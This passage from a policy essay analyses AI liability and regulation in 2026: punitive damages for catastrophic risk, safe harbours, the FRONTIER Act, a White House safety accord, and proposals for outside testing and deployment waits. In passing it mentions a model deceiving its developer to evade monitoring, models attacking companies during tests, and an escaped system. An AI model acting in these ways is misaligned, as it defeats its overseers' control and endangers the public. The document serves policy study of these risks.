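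In an invented example, releasing a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also creates a 10% chance of a smaller failure, from the same cause, that would do $50 million of harm. To make the developer face the full cost in advance, a court would charge it $10 billion if the smaller failure happened, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. The developer would also pay the victims $50 million.

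If an alignment advance halves the chance of disaster, the expected charge falls to $500 million, which rewards the developer for using it. If the developer then feels safe enough to build a riskier system, the charge rises again. Weil would also require insurance, so that developers could pay and insurers would have a reason to inspect them.

The idea has serious difficulties, though:

- **Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.** Experts disagree about it by a factor of ten or more, and the charge would vary by the same factor.
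- **The disaster might come first.** Developers pay only if a smaller failure happens before the catastrophe and someone traces it to the same cause.
- **A developer could prevent the small failures and leave the large one.** If it cut the chance of the smaller failure to 1%, its expected charge would fall by nine-tenths unless the court raised the award to $100 billion.
- **American law limits punitive damages.** They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the example, that limit would leave the developer facing an expected charge of $45 million instead of $1 billion.

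Some people would argue that developers don't receive all the benefits of AI, so making them pay for all the harm could stop them building useful systems. This worry is reasonable when liability might delay a new medicine, but it is a weaker reason to leave catastrophic harm out of what developers must pay for, since a government can reward useful research in other ways.

How well the charge would protect foreigners depends on whether courts would count their losses. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a court that considered only American deaths would ignore most of the harm in a global catastrophe. Foreign victims can also struggle to get a hearing. After gas from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, an American court sent the victims' case against Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant, to India. The company settled there for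 $470 million. People harmed by a government's use of AI would face a further obstacle, because states are usually immune from lawsuits in foreign courts.

### AI liability law in late 2026

Existing law covers ordinary harms from AI much better than catastrophes. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies are liable without proof of negligence if a defect kills or injures someone or damages their property. This protects bystanders as well as customers, and it applies to American systems sold in Europe. But victims still have to show that the system was defective, and companies don't have to pay under the directive for risking a disaster that never happens. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules.

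In the United States, victims rely mainly on state law, which lets them sue for negligence or defective products. Some members of Congress want to limit this liability. In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo proposes that a federal agency define the industry's best safety practices. A model that met them for a category of risk would receive a "safe harbor" from state liability for that category.

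A safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to adopt the best available safety methods. But, like a negligence rule, it would let a careful developer create more risk without paying for it. It would also rule out strict liability under state law for qualifying models. An alignment technique that became industry best practice could then free developers from liability and encourage them to build more dangerous systems.

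*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which two members introduced in July 2026 with four cosponsors, covers oversight, independent evaluation and incident reporting. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it is the core of a longer draft bill. Its "critical safety incidents" include loss of control and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This is a large exception for foreign populations, who may have more to fear from a military system that follows orders than from a company's accident.

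### Payment compared with limits on risk

Charging a lab for risk and limiting the risk have different effects when alignment improves, as Trammell's model of a single lab can show. As before, safety work rises from two units to four, and one outsider would die in a catastrophe but gains nothing from the lab's extra capability. The rules in the table are additions to the model.

| Rule | Two units of safety work | Four units of safety work |
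|---|---|---|
| None | Capability 1, survival 61% | Capability 3, survival 47% |
| The lab pays the outsider's expected loss in advance | Capability 0, survival 100% | Capability 2, survival 61% |
| The chance of survival must be at least 61% | Capability 1, survival 61% | Capability 2, survival 61% |
| Capability must not exceed 1 | Capability 1, survival 61% | Capability 1, survival 78% |

The charge makes the lab more careful at both levels of safety work, but the lab still takes more risk when safety work advances. Paying the outsider in advance covers their expected loss, though not everyone would accept money for a 39% chance of death. Charging for more outsiders makes the lab more cautious. With two outsiders, it would choose a capability of only 1 at four units of safety work. With billions, it would not deploy a risky system until there was vastly more safety work, so the result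 depends heavily on whether the calculation also includes what outsiders would gain from AI.

Under a limit on risk, a lab can use all of a safety advance to make its system more capable. Only a limit on capability gives outsiders the full safety gain, but it sacrifices the benefits of a better system. A regulator could raise the capability limit gradually, so that part of the gain makes outsiders safer and part allows a more capable system.

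### An accord on safety controls

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains neither a charge nor a limit of this kind. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, they agreed to four layers of checks:

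1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and should stop it from hacking other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Its controls could protect outsiders, including foreigners, from accidents like the ones where models attacked real companies during tests. But it gives those outsiders no right to compensation, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

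Audits also don't limit how fast labs develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the effect of this with a model of three racing labs. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, it would be about 4%. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, but the difference has a more general cause, since an audit doesn't reduce what a lab gains by finishing first.

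The labs can't easily fix this among themselves. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down fails because each lab gains by breaking it. An agreement between competitors could also raise antitrust questions. Another option in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so nobody can get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released.

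### Outside testing and a compulsory wait

Anthropic had asked Congress for binding rules before the accord. Its June 2026 proposal would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

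Amodei's plan of November 2026 also covers what companies do before they release a model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main provisions. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training as well as releases. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

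The power to block works like the limit on risk in the table, so outsiders would gain from better alignment only if the government tightened its standard. The wait is closer to a limit on capability, since better alignment wouldn't automatically shorten it. During the wait, evaluators could discover that a method the company trusted didn't work, which would reduce the lulling effect.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it applied throughout the period. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would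 rather directly limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on rules that require judging whether a model is safe enough.

Amodei wants the government to block models that present an unacceptable risk "to the public". If American officials took that to mean the American public, most precautions against loss of control would still protect foreigners, because an escaped system would endanger them too. Foreigners would get much less protection from a system that endangered only people abroad. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Foreign governments have no similar way to tighten the rules for an American lab's internal research.

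American rules wouldn't bind Chinese labs either. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei supports coordinating with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. He also welcomes a White House plan for a hotline through which the two countries would report AI incidents. The hotline could give people abroad the early warning they didn't get after Chernobyl, though it wouldn't compensate anyone.
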